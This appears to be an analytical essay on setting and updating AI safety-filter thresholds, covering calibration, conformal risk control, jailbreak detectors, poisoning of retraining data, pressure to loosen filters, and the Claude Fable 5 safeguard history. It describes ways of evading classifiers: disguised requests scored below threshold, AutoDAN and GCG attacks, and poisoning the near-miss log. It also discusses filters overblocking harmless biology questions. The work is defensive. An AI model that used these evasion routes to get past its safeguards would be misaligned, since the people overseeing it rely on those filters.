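| Response | What it changes | What it needs | What it repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
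| Move the threshold | The score at which blocking starts | Known harmless examples, scored by the current classifier | Scores that have all moved up or down, as after a model update |
| Correct for prevalence | Every probability, by one factor on the odds | An estimate of the new prevalence | Label shift |
| Refit the map from scores to probabilities | The probability attached to each score | Labels from the whole range of scores | Wrong probabilities from a classifier that still ranks well |
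| Retrain | The ranking itself | Many labelled examples of what the classifier gets wrong | New disguises, new policies, new kinds of harmless request |

Only retraining changes the order in which the classifier ranks exchanges. The other responses can do no more than a well-chosen threshold could. For example, the attackers disguised 200 requests so that they scored below 0.20, which cut recall from 60% to 30%. If the provider lowered its threshold to 0.20, it would block 99,800 exchanges a day instead of 800, and recall would rise only to 57%.

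### The cost-based threshold

To choose a threshold, a provider has to compare the costs of its two kinds of error. Let C_fp be the cost of a false positive, C_miss the cost of a miss, and p the probability that an exchange is harmful. Blocking the exchange costs (1 − p) × C_fp on average, and allowing it costs p × C_miss. Blocking is cheaper when

p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_fp

which rearranges to

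p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_miss)

If a miss costs nine times as much as a false positive, the provider should block anything with more than a 10% chance of being harmful. In the worked example, each step down in the threshold buys less:

| Threshold lowered | Harmful exchanges caught | Harmless exchanges blocked | Harmless blocks per catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 0.80 | 400 | 600 | 1.5 |
| From 0.80 to 0.50 | 90 | 8,910 | 99 |
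| From 0.50 to 0.20 | 90 | 89,910 | 999 |
| From 0.20 to 0 | 90 | 899,910 | 9,999 |

The last column is also the cost ratio at which each step breaks even. Lowering the threshold to 0.50 is worthwhile if a miss costs more than 99 times as much as a false positive. A provider that keeps its threshold at 0.80 is therefore behaving as if the ratio were somewhere between 1.5 and 99, whether or not anyone there has thought about it. (These are averages for each range. Exchanges that score 0.78 are probably harmful more often than those that score 0.52, so a ratio of 60 might justify a threshold of, say, 0.70.)

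The formula requires an actual probability of harm, not the classifier's raw score. At a ratio of 99, the provider should block anything with more than a 1% chance of harm, but if it set the threshold at a score of 0.01, it would block at least 100,000 exchanges a day.

A single cost ratio also hides differences in severity. Suppose a false positive costs 1 unit, a missed piece of harassment 20, and a missed request for help with a pathogen 100,000. If all 90 misses in the near-miss band were harassment, blocking the band would avoid 1,800 units of harm at a cost of 8,910, so it wouldn't be worth it. If just one of the 90 were a pathogen request, blocking would avoid more than 100,000 units. With several types of harm, the rule becomes

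block if the sum of p_k × C_k is more than (1 − p) × C_fp

where p_k is the probability of harm type k and C_k is its cost. In practice this means a separate threshold for each type. With these costs, the provider should block harassment at a probability of about 4.8% and pathogen requests at 0.001%.

Nobody can measure precisely how much harm a missed jailbreak will do, but some of the factors are known. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed four criteria for judging a jailbreak's severity: how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many harmful tasks it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others can find it. Amazon researchers had got Claude Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, but several less capable models could find the same ones, so a miss of that kind adds little to what attackers can already do. The potential harm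 from a miss also rises as models improve. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was better at cyber tasks.

A provider can also make false positives less harmful by sending blocked requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them. If a weaker answer bothers a user a tenth as much as a refusal, and the weaker model gives attackers no useful help, blocking the near-miss band is worthwhile once a miss is 9.9 times as bad as a refusal. This helps explain why Anthropic could launch Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. The company judged that misuse might be catastrophic, and biology users still got answers from a less capable model.

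A formula can make guesses look like measurements. Abdulkadir (2025), in *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, let an optimizer choose safety settings by minimizing a single score, which gave a weight of 0.4 to each of two kinds of successful attack, 0.1 to harmful-looking answers to harmless prompts, and 0.1 to delay. Abdulkadir picked those weights by hand and suggests that a real product should treat the goals separately. It is still better to write the weights down, because colleagues can then dispute them.

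### Correcting for new prevalence

When harmful traffic triples, the harmful share of the near-miss band rises from 1% to 2.9%, and the break-even ratio for blocking the band falls from 99 to 33. A provider that considers a miss as bad as 50 false positives should therefore keep its threshold at 0.80 on an ordinary day and lower it to 0.50 during the surge.

The provider needs only the new prevalence to correct its classifier's probabilities for label shift. In 2002 Marco Saerens and colleagues published a way to estimate it from unlabelled items. The provider averages the classifier's probabilities to get a first estimate, corrects each probability to match that estimate, averages again, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. The method assumes that the original probabilities were calibrated and that only prevalence has changed. The second assumption fails on the day of the harmless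 questions about a software flaw. Those questions would raise the estimated prevalence, and the provider would lower its threshold when it was already blocking too much.

### Refitting the map from scores to probabilities

If the probabilities are wrong in a more complicated way, the provider can fit a new map from scores to probabilities. Platt scaling, which John Platt introduced in 1999, uses an S-shaped curve:

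p = σ(a × z + b), where z = log(s / (1 − s))

Here s is the score, and the provider chooses the a and b that best fit its labelled examples. Fitting two numbers doesn't take many labels, but the curve may have the wrong shape. In the worked example, a curve that passes through 40% harmful at the midpoint of the top score range and 1% at the midpoint of the next predicts about 5 harmful exchanges among the 900,000 with the lowest scores, when there are actually 90.

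Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower chance of harm. Suppose reviewers find that 3% of exchanges scoring between 0.60 and 0.70 are harmful, but only 1% of those between 0.70 and 0.80. The method merges the two ranges and gives both the pooled share, which is 2% if they contain equal numbers of labels. With enough labels it would recover the shares in the worked example, but it follows the sample closely, so if reviewers labelled 900 of the lowest-scoring exchanges and found nothing harmful, as they usually would, it would estimate the chance of harm there as zero.

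That flexibility can also make the map unstable. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, tested both refitting and retraining on default predictions for 1.35 million loans. Refitting an isotonic map every year cut the average calibration error from 0.035 to 0.026, but performance varied more from year to year than it did with the model left unchanged. The evidence on this variation is weak because the data cover only nine years. The result for ranking is clearer, since AUROC stayed at 0.608 with yearly refitting but rose to 0.661 with yearly retraining.

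Refitting also does little for a classifier that gives only a few different scores. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) asked language models to score emails for phishing and got only 10 or 11 distinct values. When they set thresholds for a low false-positive rate, isotonic regression led to the same decisions as the raw scores.

### Conformal risk control

A provider may want a limit on missed harm that doesn't depend on its probabilities being right. Conformal risk control sets the threshold directly from labelled examples. *CORA* (2026) uses it to decide which actions an AI agent may take on a phone without asking, and the same calculation works for a filter. The provider labels n random exchanges and counts m(t), the number of harmful ones that score below a possible threshold t. It then chooses the highest t for which

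(m(t) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the largest acceptable share of misses in all traffic. The added 1 allows for the possibility that the next exchange is a miss. If new traffic is exchangeable with the labelled sample, the chance that the next exchange is a miss is at most α, however badly calibrated the classifier is.

The guarantee requires many labels when harm is rare. Suppose the provider in the example will accept 300 misses per million exchanges, so α is 0.0003. It needs at least 3,333 labels before any threshold can satisfy the formula, even one with no misses. With 10,000 labels, it can allow two misses. The current threshold of 0.80 has a true rate of 270 misses per million, which meets the limit, but a sample of 10,000 contains 2.7 misses on average. About half of all samples would therefore contain three or more and force the provider to lower its threshold unnecessarily.

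The limit also holds only on average over many possible samples, so an unlucky one can produce a threshold that lets through too much. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) describes a stricter version, which keeps the true error rate within the limit with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The standard form adds a safety allowance to the measured rate:

√(log(2/δ) / (2n))

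where δ is the accepted chance of failure. For 10,000 labels and a δ of 5%, the allowance is about 1.4%, or 45 times the provider's limit. Formulas designed for rare errors do better, but by the rule of three even they need about 10,000 labels with no misses among them.

Limiting false positives is much easier, because harmless examples are plentiful. Bista and colleagues filtered phishing emails with a conformal threshold, which guaranteed a limit on the false-positive rate but not on missed phishing emails. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the classifier, the false-positive rate fell from 4.0% to 0.8%, and recall fell from 93.8% to 87.5%.

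### Online conformal updates

Conformal risk control assumes that new traffic resembles the labelled sample, and reweighting old labels to fit new traffic can fail silently, as it did in Leong's tests. Online methods avoid the assumption by adjusting the threshold after every exchange. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced the idea in 2021 for sets of predictions. Adapted to a filter, the rule is

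new threshold = old threshold + η × (α − miss)

where "miss" is 1 if the exchange was a miss and 0 if it wasn't, and η sets the size of the steps. Each miss lowers the threshold by almost η, and every other exchange raises it by a tiny amount. At a threshold of zero the filter blocks everything and there can be no more misses, so there is a limit to how many can accumulate. Over T exchanges,

average miss rate ≤ α + (starting threshold + η) / (η × T)

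This guarantee holds for any sequence of traffic, including one an attacker designs. With an α of 0.00027, a starting threshold of 0.80 and an η of 0.001, the filter would let through an average of at most 297 harmful exchanges a day over a month. The limit for the first day is 1,071, so the guarantee is weak in the short run.

A bigger obstacle is that the provider would have to know about every miss, which means correctly labelling 999,000 allowed exchanges a day. If reviewers labelled only 2,700 at random, each miss they found would stand for 370, so finding one would lower the threshold from 0.80 to 0.43. The provider could use smaller steps, but then the guarantee would take years to become useful.

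The rule also loosens the filter during quiet periods. A day without misses would raise the threshold by 0.27, from 0.80 to above 1, and the filter would block nothing the next morning. A fixed upper limit on the threshold prevents this without weakening the guarantee. For a filter for rare harms, online updates seem more useful as a signal for staff than as an automatic control.

### When to retrain

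Retraining can make a classifier stricter or teach it a finer distinction. Anthropic's response to the Amazon report mostly made its classifier stricter. A newly trained classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. For biology, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define what the classifier should block, describing benign uses in detail, then produced new training data and retrained. In Anthropic's tests, biology requests fell back to the weaker model about 85% less often, and the new version still generally caught harmful and dual-use research requests.

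Some classifiers read the policy as part of their instructions, so they can follow a changed definition of harm without retraining. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter of this kind at Uber, which keeps customer-service agents to their intended tasks. After the researchers studied its errors and reworded the list of permitted requests, the filter caught 93.5% of out-of-scope messages, up from 83.3%, while its false-positive rate stayed just under 4%. The researchers measured this gain on the same benchmark the errors came from, so it may be smaller on new traffic.

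### JailbreaksOverTime

Retraining needs labels, and people can't label everything. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a jailbreak detector can keep up by learning from its own decisions. The dataset covers ten months, from February to December 2023, and has 19,650 harmless prompts from WildChat and about 3,900 jailbreaks. Roughly 900 of the jailbreaks came from forums and prompt-sharing sites, and the researchers checked them by hand. To simulate what attackers might have used, they drew the other 3,000 from a set of 76 jailbreaks on a website where users voted on them, taking ten a day and favoring those that were popular or gaining votes.

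The researchers first trained a detector on one month of labelled prompts and left it unchanged. At a fixed threshold, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. They then retrained it every week, adding its own labels for that week's prompts to the training data as if they were correct. Each new version labelled the following week's prompts. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, weekly retraining cut the average miss rate from about 4% to 0.3%, the same as retraining on human labels for every prompt.

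*JailbreaksOverTime* also shows how easily this success can disappear. The table gives the share of jailbreaks caught:

| Setup | False-positive rate | Never retrained | Own labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month of starting labels, weekly retraining | 0.1% | 95.8% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| One week of starting labels, weekly retraining | 0.3% | 95.5% | 97.3% | 99.8% |
| One week of starting labels, monthly retraining | 0.3% | 95.5% | 95.6% | 99.8% |
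| One month of starting labels, weekly retraining of the final layer only | 1% | 96.4% | 95.6% | 99.9% |

Self-training works when each new jailbreak shares enough wording with older ones for the detector to recognize it. The detector labels the new jailbreak as harmful, learns its unfamiliar phrases, and can then recognize the next variation. If an attack has nothing in common with earlier ones, this process fails. The researchers tested the self-trained detector on AutoDAN and GCG, two kinds of computer-generated attack that weren't in the dataset. Among the prompts that drew a harmful answer, it caught 10% for AutoDAN and 14% for GCG.

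For such cases they built a second system, active monitoring, which tests a prompt's effect instead of its wording. It starts with prompts that produced a harmful answer, separates the reusable jailbreak from the request, and combines the jailbreak with ten other forbidden requests, each for a different type of harm. If the answers include at least five types of harm, it labels the prompt as a jailbreak. It caught 51% of the effective AutoDAN prompts and 79% of the effective GCG prompts. On the main dataset it missed 4.1% of effective jailbreaks at a false-positive rate of 1%, so it was less accurate than the detector on familiar attacks.

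The dataset is more favorable to self-training than live traffic would be. About one in six of its prompts is a jailbreak, so at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about 99.5% of the detector's "harmful" labels are correct. At the worked example's prevalence of 0.067%, only 40% of the same detector's "harmful" labels would be correct. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers don't know about the detector or adapt to it.

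### How self-labelling confirms existing errors

In the worked example, a classifier that labelled its own training data would label 1,000 exchanges harmful, 600 of them wrongly, and would label the 270 misses harmless. Training on a disguised request that scored 0.05 would then lower the scores for similar wording, and the next version might score the same request 0.02. Repeating the process makes the classifier more confident without making it more accurate.

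The provider may not notice this if it also grades the new version with the classifier's own labels. Abdulkadir used one classifier both to block answers and to measure how many harmful ones got through, and warns that any blind spot would affect both the blocking and the measurement.

Correcting a classifier requires some labels from outside it. These can come from people, active monitoring, or the self-assessment that Zhang and colleagues describe. Piet and colleagues estimated that active monitoring could detect three-quarters of their detector's misses that led to a harmful answer.

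### Labelling near the threshold

Active learning means choosing which items to label so that a classifier learns the most from each label. These are usually the items the classifier is unsure about, which for a filter are those close to the threshold on either side. If reviewers label 900 exchanges from the near-miss band, they find about nine harmful ones to train on, compared with an average of 0.6 in a random sample of the same size from all traffic. The harmless exchanges are also useful for training because they are examples of innocent requests that resemble attacks.

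But this leaves out the 180 misses that scored below the band, which the classifier got most wrong. It also gives a distorted picture of traffic. When Piet and colleagues retrained their detector each week on only the most uncertain half of its self-labelled data, it caught 97.8% of jailbreaks at a 1% false-positive rate, slightly fewer than the 98.0% it caught without retraining. With only the most uncertain tenth, where its own labels were least reliable, it caught 96.8%.

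Correct labels don't fully solve the problem, as the security company Sangfor found with a filter it retrains on threats its customers encounter. Each round of retraining begins when staff confirm that a new kind of harmful content has been getting through (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*). Language models then write about 4,000 labelled examples, half of them harmless, and the current filter judges each one eight times. An example counts as hard if the filter ever misjudges it or if the filter's average confidence is 0.8 or less. The new training set keeps every hard example and a sample of the easy ones.

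When the researchers left out the easy examples, F1 fell by about nine points in both cases they tested. The old filter mostly allowed requests for help with gambling, so the hard examples there were mainly harmful. Training on them alone produced a filter that blocked 8.8% of harmless requests, compared with 1.5% for the full method. In the role-play jailbreak case, the old filter had blocked nearly everything, so the hard examples were mainly harmless, and the new filter missed 10.6% of attacks instead of 2.3%. A provider that retrained only on confirmed misses from its near-miss band would probably get many more false positives, as in the gambling case.

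Sangfor's examples are labelled, so the hard ones include those the filter got wrong with complete confidence, which sampling near the threshold would miss. Sangfor also looks for conversations unlike anything in the training data, whatever their score, and sends groups of at least 30 similar ones to staff. A provider with a limited budget could similarly split its labels among the band near the threshold, unfamiliar traffic and a random sample of everything else.

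### Poisoned training data

Anyone who can send a prompt can add to the near-miss log, so attackers can try to shape what the next classifier learns. They might send many harmless prompts that resemble a planned attack, hoping the new classifier will treat the attack as safe too. Others might try to get ordinary requests blocked so that the provider loosens the filter. The risk is greatest if the provider retrains automatically on the classifier's own labels, because then nobody checks the training data.

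One defence against poisoning is to limit how much any one source can contribute. Pal and colleagues remove duplicates, record where each example came from, and cap the number from each source. Ming and colleagues still require a person to confirm each new threat before retraining, and say they keep this step because it makes the process hard to poison. The secret set of harmful prompts that protects a threshold reset can also reveal poisoning in known areas of harm, as long as none of the prompts came from recent traffic.

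### A safe update procedure

Before updating a classifier, the provider should split its labelled examples into training and test sets. At Uber, Pal and colleagues keep near-duplicates and variants from the same attack campaign on the same side of the split, since otherwise a classifier could pass the test by recognizing examples it had trained on. Each new version has to pass three test sets: clear-cut cases that every version must get right, difficult attacks, and samples of live traffic. Cunningham and colleagues warn that teams can overfit to automated tests, so they had people attack each new system. In about 1,700 hours of attempts on the final system, the attackers found one serious vulnerability.

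Fixed limits make it harder to justify releasing a weak version. Sangfor releases a new filter only if its F1 is at least 95 on the new threat and has fallen by no more than five points on any earlier threat. The second rule compares each version only with the one before, so F1 on an earlier threat could fall by five points in every round. That didn't happen over the six rounds the company reports (F1 on the first threat went from 96.7 to 96.2), but it would be safer to compare each version with a fixed baseline as well.

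The new version should then run in shadow on the same traffic as the old one. A disagreement between the two doesn't show which is wrong, so reviewers need to label those exchanges, but they can skip the rest. Suppose each version blocks 1,000 exchanges in a day, 800 of them in common. Reviewers find that 50 of the 200 exchanges blocked only by the old version are harmful, compared with 120 of the 200 blocked only by the new one. With 400 labels, they have learned that the new version catches 70 more harmful exchanges, with a standard error of about 13. If the provider had instead compared the old version on Monday with the new one on Tuesday, the standard error would have been about 30, even if the traffic were otherwise the same.

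After the shadow run, the provider can let the new version block a small share of traffic. This tests false positives and the software well but recall poorly, because 1% of a day's traffic in the example contains only about seven harmful exchanges. The provider should also limit how far the threshold can move in one update, and how far it can move in total before someone reviews the original choice. It makes sense to apply these limits mainly to increases, since staff may need to lower the threshold at once during an attack.

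The provider should store the classifier, its threshold and its probability map together so that it can quickly restore the previous version if an update goes wrong. A threshold of 0.80 for one classifier may be far too strict or too loose for another. Uber stores each policy as a fixed snapshot, so a failed update leaves the old one in place. Sangfor trains every version from the same base model instead of continuing from the last one, so it can discard a bad round without carrying its effects forward. Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the surrounding software could be as effective as a jailbreak, so after any update or rollback the provider should send some known harmful prompts through the live system and check that it blocks them.

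## Why filters get loosened, and when they should be

Rules for updating a classifier matter most when people at the company want to raise its threshold so that it blocks less. They often want this because the company hears constantly about harmless requests that the filter blocked and almost never about harmful ones that it allowed. Some of this pressure is justified, since blocking a doctor or a security engineer does real harm. But the company would face much the same pressure if the filter were already too weak.

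### The loosening loop

When a filter blocks a nurse's question about an overdose, the nurse may write to customer support, post a screenshot or switch to another company's model. Someone who asks for working malware and gets it has no reason to complain. Suppose that in the worked example, one in 20 of the 600 daily false positives leads to a complaint. The provider receives 30 complaints a day about overblocking, while the 270 daily misses might lead to one report a month, from a researcher or the police.

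Staff look into the complaints by reading blocked exchanges, and most of those turn out to be harmless. The errors are concentrated just above the threshold:

| Score | Blocked | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 or above | 400 | 300 | 100 |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | 600 | 100 | 500 |

Someone therefore proposes raising the threshold to 0.90, with these results:

| | Threshold 0.80 | Threshold 0.90 | Visible in blocked items alone |
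|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanges blocked | 1,000 | 400 | Yes |
| Harmless exchanges blocked | 600 | 100 | Yes |
| Precision | 40% | 75% | Yes |
| Misses | 270 | 370 | No |
| Recall | 60% | 45% | No |

A dashboard of blocked items would show only improvement. Blocks fall by 60%, precision nearly doubles and complaints drop from 30 a day to five. The 100 extra misses generate no complaints, so the next proposal starts from a threshold of 0.90. If the classifier ranks content well, precision will rise again at 0.92 and 0.95. A team that judged its filter by precision would have no reason to stop raising the threshold until the filter blocked almost nothing.

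Reviewing near misses may not reveal the problem. If the near-miss band stays at 0.50 to 0.80, the 600 newly allowed exchanges score above it but below the new threshold, so nobody blocks or reads them. A provider that estimated recall from its blocked exchanges and the near-miss band would see the estimate fall only from 82% to 77%. If it extended the band up to the new threshold, the estimate would fall to 61%.

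The provider could have predicted the drop in recall before making the change. Reviewers had labelled the blocked exchanges, so they knew that 100 of the 400 harmful ones scored below 0.90. Recall would therefore fall by a quarter of its starting value, however many harmful exchanges the filter was already missing.

### Near misses that feel like successes

Experiments suggest that people also misjudge the near misses they do hear about. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley (2008) asked people to rate the manager of an unmanned space mission. The manager's decisions were the same in every version, but the mission succeeded, failed or escaped failure only by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and well above the one whose mission failed.

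In another of their experiments, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through a likely dust storm or wait. Everyone received the same odds of damage. Those who also heard that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed were more likely to drive. Hearing this added nothing to what they already knew about the odds, but it made the danger seem smaller.

A provider doesn't know its odds, so a month without serious injuries after raising the threshold is some evidence that the change was safe, but very weak evidence. Suppose one miss in 100,000 leads to a serious injury. The chance of a month without one is then 92% with 270 misses a day and 89% with 370. The provider also may not learn of an injury when there is one.

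The way a near miss is described can change how people respond to it. Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin (2012) distinguished resilient near misses, in which a disaster didn't happen, from vulnerable ones, in which a disaster almost happened. Hearing about the first kind made people complacent about hazards such as hurricanes, while hearing about the second kind counteracted this. Peter Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) found a similar pattern in US airline records from 1990 to 2007. Airlines improved after accidents and after near misses with an obvious danger, but not after those without clear warning signs.

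Most entries in a filter's log are of the second, unalarming type. "Allowed, no known harm" reads like a success. If the entry instead said that the model fully answered a request for ransomware, and that the user happened to be a hired tester, readers would see that only luck prevented harm. The participants in these studies weren't running AI filters, but a provider loses little by including such details in its reports.

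### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and the designers assumed that hot gas would never damage them. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one. They calculated that a ring could lose even more material and still seal, so they treated the damage as a tolerable risk.

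More erosion followed on later flights. In April 1985 one of the main rings failed to seal at all, and gas damaged the backup ring behind it. The shuttle still landed safely, and flights continued. Vaughan argues that the people involved were mostly following NASA's rules. They analyzed each new problem and took it through formal reviews, but they judged it against the damage they had already accepted, so they kept accepting more.

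Thresholds can move in the same way. Suppose the provider raises the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 in five steps of 0.02, and the harmful exchanges are spread evenly over that range. With each step, the filter misses another 20 harmful exchanges a day, about 5% to 6% of what it was catching before that step. A reviewer who compares each proposal with the previous setting sees a small loss and a large drop in complaints every time. After five approvals, the filter catches 300 harmful exchanges a day instead of 400, a loss that nobody approved as a whole.

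### Alert fatigue

Too many false alarms can also make a warning system less safe. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of drug-safety alerts in hospital computer systems. In a 2017 study of 112 primary-care clinicians, Jessica Ancker and colleagues found that each additional reminder during a patient's visit made clinicians about 30% less likely to accept a reminder.

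Karen Nanji and colleagues (2014) checked a sample of overridden medication alerts and judged that about half of the overrides were appropriate. Hospitals often respond to overrides by turning off the least useful alerts so that doctors will pay more attention to the rest. Loosening the system this way may prevent more harm than it causes.

That argument applies to the people who read a filter's output, but not directly to a filter that blocks automatically, because software isn't subject to fatigue. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had volunteers search for tools in cluttered images, a task modeled on baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

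One exchange in 100 in the near-miss band is harmful, the same rate as in Wolfe's hardest condition. If reviewers missed 30% of the harmful exchanges, they would find 63 a day instead of 90. Reading text differs from searching images, so 30% is only a rough guide, but any misses would make the band look safer than it is. A provider can measure the miss rate by mixing known harmful exchanges into the review queue and counting how many the reviewers catch.

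### A filter changes the traffic it filters

People change what they send when a filter blocks them, but the comparison between 0.80 and 0.90 assumed that they would send the same requests at either threshold. Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call it performative prediction when a model's decisions change the data that people later use to judge it.

Let θ stand for the filter's settings and D(θ) for the traffic that arrives when those settings are in force. What the provider should minimize is

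PR(θ) = average cost of using θ on traffic from D(θ)

What it usually does is look at today's traffic, which the current settings θₜ helped to produce, and choose

θₜ₊₁ = the settings with the lowest average cost on traffic from D(θₜ)

Suppose a miss costs four times as much as a false positive. Suppose also that attackers notice when the filter gets weaker, so that harmful traffic triples at a threshold of 0.90 and returns to normal at 0.80. The table gives the daily cost, counting each false positive as 1 and each miss as 4:

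| | 670 harmful exchanges a day | 2,010 harmful exchanges a day |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.80 | 1,680 | 3,840 |
| Threshold 0.90 | 1,580 | 4,540 |

At 0.80, the provider sees the traffic in the first column and concludes that 0.90 would have a slightly lower cost. It raises the threshold, the attackers arrive, and the cost rises to 4,540. Now the second column applies, so 0.80 appears to have the lower cost. The provider lowers the threshold, the attackers leave, and 0.90 looks better again. This cycle could repeat forever. Once attackers have responded to the threshold, the only two possible outcomes are 0.80 with little harmful traffic, at a cost of 1,680, and 0.90 with a lot, at 4,540.

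Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex and the traffic responds weakly enough to the model. Even then, it may converge to settings that are best for the traffic they attract but worse overall than other settings. A filter that deters attackers is especially easy to undervalue, because the attacks it prevents never appear in the log.

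Harmless users also react to the filter. If half of the people behind the 600 false positives gave up and went elsewhere, the filter would block 700 exchanges a day instead of 1,000. Precision would rise from 40% to 57%, but only because the filter had driven customers away. A shadow test would not measure any of these effects, because users never experience the new threshold. To measure them, the provider has to apply the threshold to a share of users for long enough that they react.

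### Filters that deployers can adjust

Providers don't make all of these decisions. Many let the companies that build on their models adjust the filters for common kinds of harm, such as hate speech, sexual content and violence. In 2025, the main cloud services had these rules:

| Service | Choices | Default | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Azure OpenAI | Block at low, medium or high severity and above | Medium | Needed to turn filters off or to have them only label content |
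| Google's Gemini API | Block at low, medium or high probability and above, or not at all | Off, for Gemini 2.5 and later | None in advance, but Google may review apps with looser settings |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Strength of none, low, medium or high | No guardrail until the deployer creates one | None |

Some protections are outside the deployer's control. Google, for example, always blocks content that endangers children. Even when filters are off by default, a model's own training makes it refuse many requests.

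Deployers have good reasons to want different settings. A crime novelist's writing tool needs to allow more violence than a children's homework helper. But a deployer hears complaints from its own users, while the harm from a miss may fall on someone who has never heard of the product. Microsoft's approval rule addresses only part of this problem. A deployer needs permission to turn a filter off but not to raise its blocking threshold from medium to high, which may let through much of the same content.

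One deployer's choice can also lower recall for the whole service. In the worked example, if customers with a fifth of the traffic turned off their filters and harmful requests were spread evenly, the provider would block 320 harmful exchanges instead of 400. Its recall would fall from 60% to 48%, even with the same threshold. Harmful requests probably wouldn't stay evenly spread, because attackers could look for the products with the weakest settings.

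Anthropic varies the safeguards on its most capable models by customer. As of November 2026, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organizations doing cybersecurity or biomedical work could apply to use Mythos, the same model as Fable with fewer restrictions. This lets the provider accommodate a vaccine laboratory without loosening the filter for everyone, but the provider then relies on its vetting and must keep monitoring the exempt traffic.

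### Claude Fable 5

The filters on Claude Fable 5 changed several times within six months, and Anthropic described most of the changes publicly. When it launched the model on June 9, 2026, Anthropic said the safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal". The model had classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy its abilities. Requests that triggered them went to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifiers redirected requests in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but these included most requests about biology and chemistry.

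Users complained at once. Silicon Canals reported that the model could not explain what a prion is and handed the question to the weaker model. Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) describes users whose sessions stopped mid-task, and a running joke that the model wouldn't say how babies are made.

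The first big change, however, made a filter stricter. The Amazon researchers had reported getting past Fable's safeguards, and on June 12 the US government responded by placing export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended both models for all users and later redeployed them, with the stricter cybersecurity classifier on Fable.

This miss had a large effect because it reached people with power over the company, which few misses do. That doesn't mean it was dangerous, since Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same. Decisions based on complaints and publicity usually favor loosening, but they can also lead a provider to tighten a filter over a minor miss while serious ones go unnoticed.

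Anthropic began loosening the filter in August, when rewritten biology rules and a retrained classifier cut fallbacks to the weaker model by about 85%. Questions about lab results, symptoms and schoolwork got through far more often, but those about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5. Anthropic defended the original overblocking by saying that perfecting the filter first would have delayed the model by weeks or months.

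Fable 5.1 followed on September 1. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, users of its programming tool Claude Code could expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cybersecurity filter. The company presented this change, along with lower prices and new privacy options, as a response to customer feedback. It also had commercial reasons to act on that feedback. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* reports that the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models said its users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interruptions.

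Overblocking also lowers a model's public test scores. On one computer-use benchmark, Fable 5.1 scored zero on every task where its safeguards intervened. Failing to block something harmful would not have lowered its score, so benchmarks add to the pressure to loosen filters.

Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November so that safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic had rejected this option in June. A delay avoids choosing between overblocking and underblocking a new model, but users have to wait for the model.

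### Whether anyone published the misses

For biology, Anthropic gave a figure for the reduction in fallbacks but described the effect on harmful requests only in words. The body of its August post says the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, which could mean a recall of 99% or of 80%.

A filter can block 85% fewer requests without letting more harm through. If the old filter blocked 1,000 requests and the new one blocks 150, the new one can still catch everything harmful that the old one caught, as long as no more than 150 of the original 1,000 were harmful. That seems likely for a filter that had been blocking nearly all biology. But in the worked example, 400 of the 1,000 blocked requests are harmful, so the same reduction would lower recall from 60% to 22% at best.

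It also isn't clear what fell by 85%. Anthropic applied the figure to all biology-related fallbacks in August but to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine in September, and only the second is a measure of false positives.

The September figure for cybersecurity has a similar problem. Anthropic described it in one place as 60% fewer false positives and in another as 60% fewer interruptions. Part of the reduction came from a policy change that allows Fable 5.1 to search source code for vulnerabilities. The old filter was therefore right to block some requests that are now allowed, and Anthropic didn't say in its announcement how much of the 60% they account for.

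The evidence about cybersecurity misses is better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports both recall on a set of harmful examples and block rates on defensive work. The classifiers "fully saturate" the harmful set, meaning they flag essentially all of it, while blocking much less defensive coding than Fable 5's did. This suggests that the filter became more accurate. But a test that a filter passes completely can't show whether a later version is slightly worse, and a fixed set of examples can't measure recall on attacks that nobody has collected.

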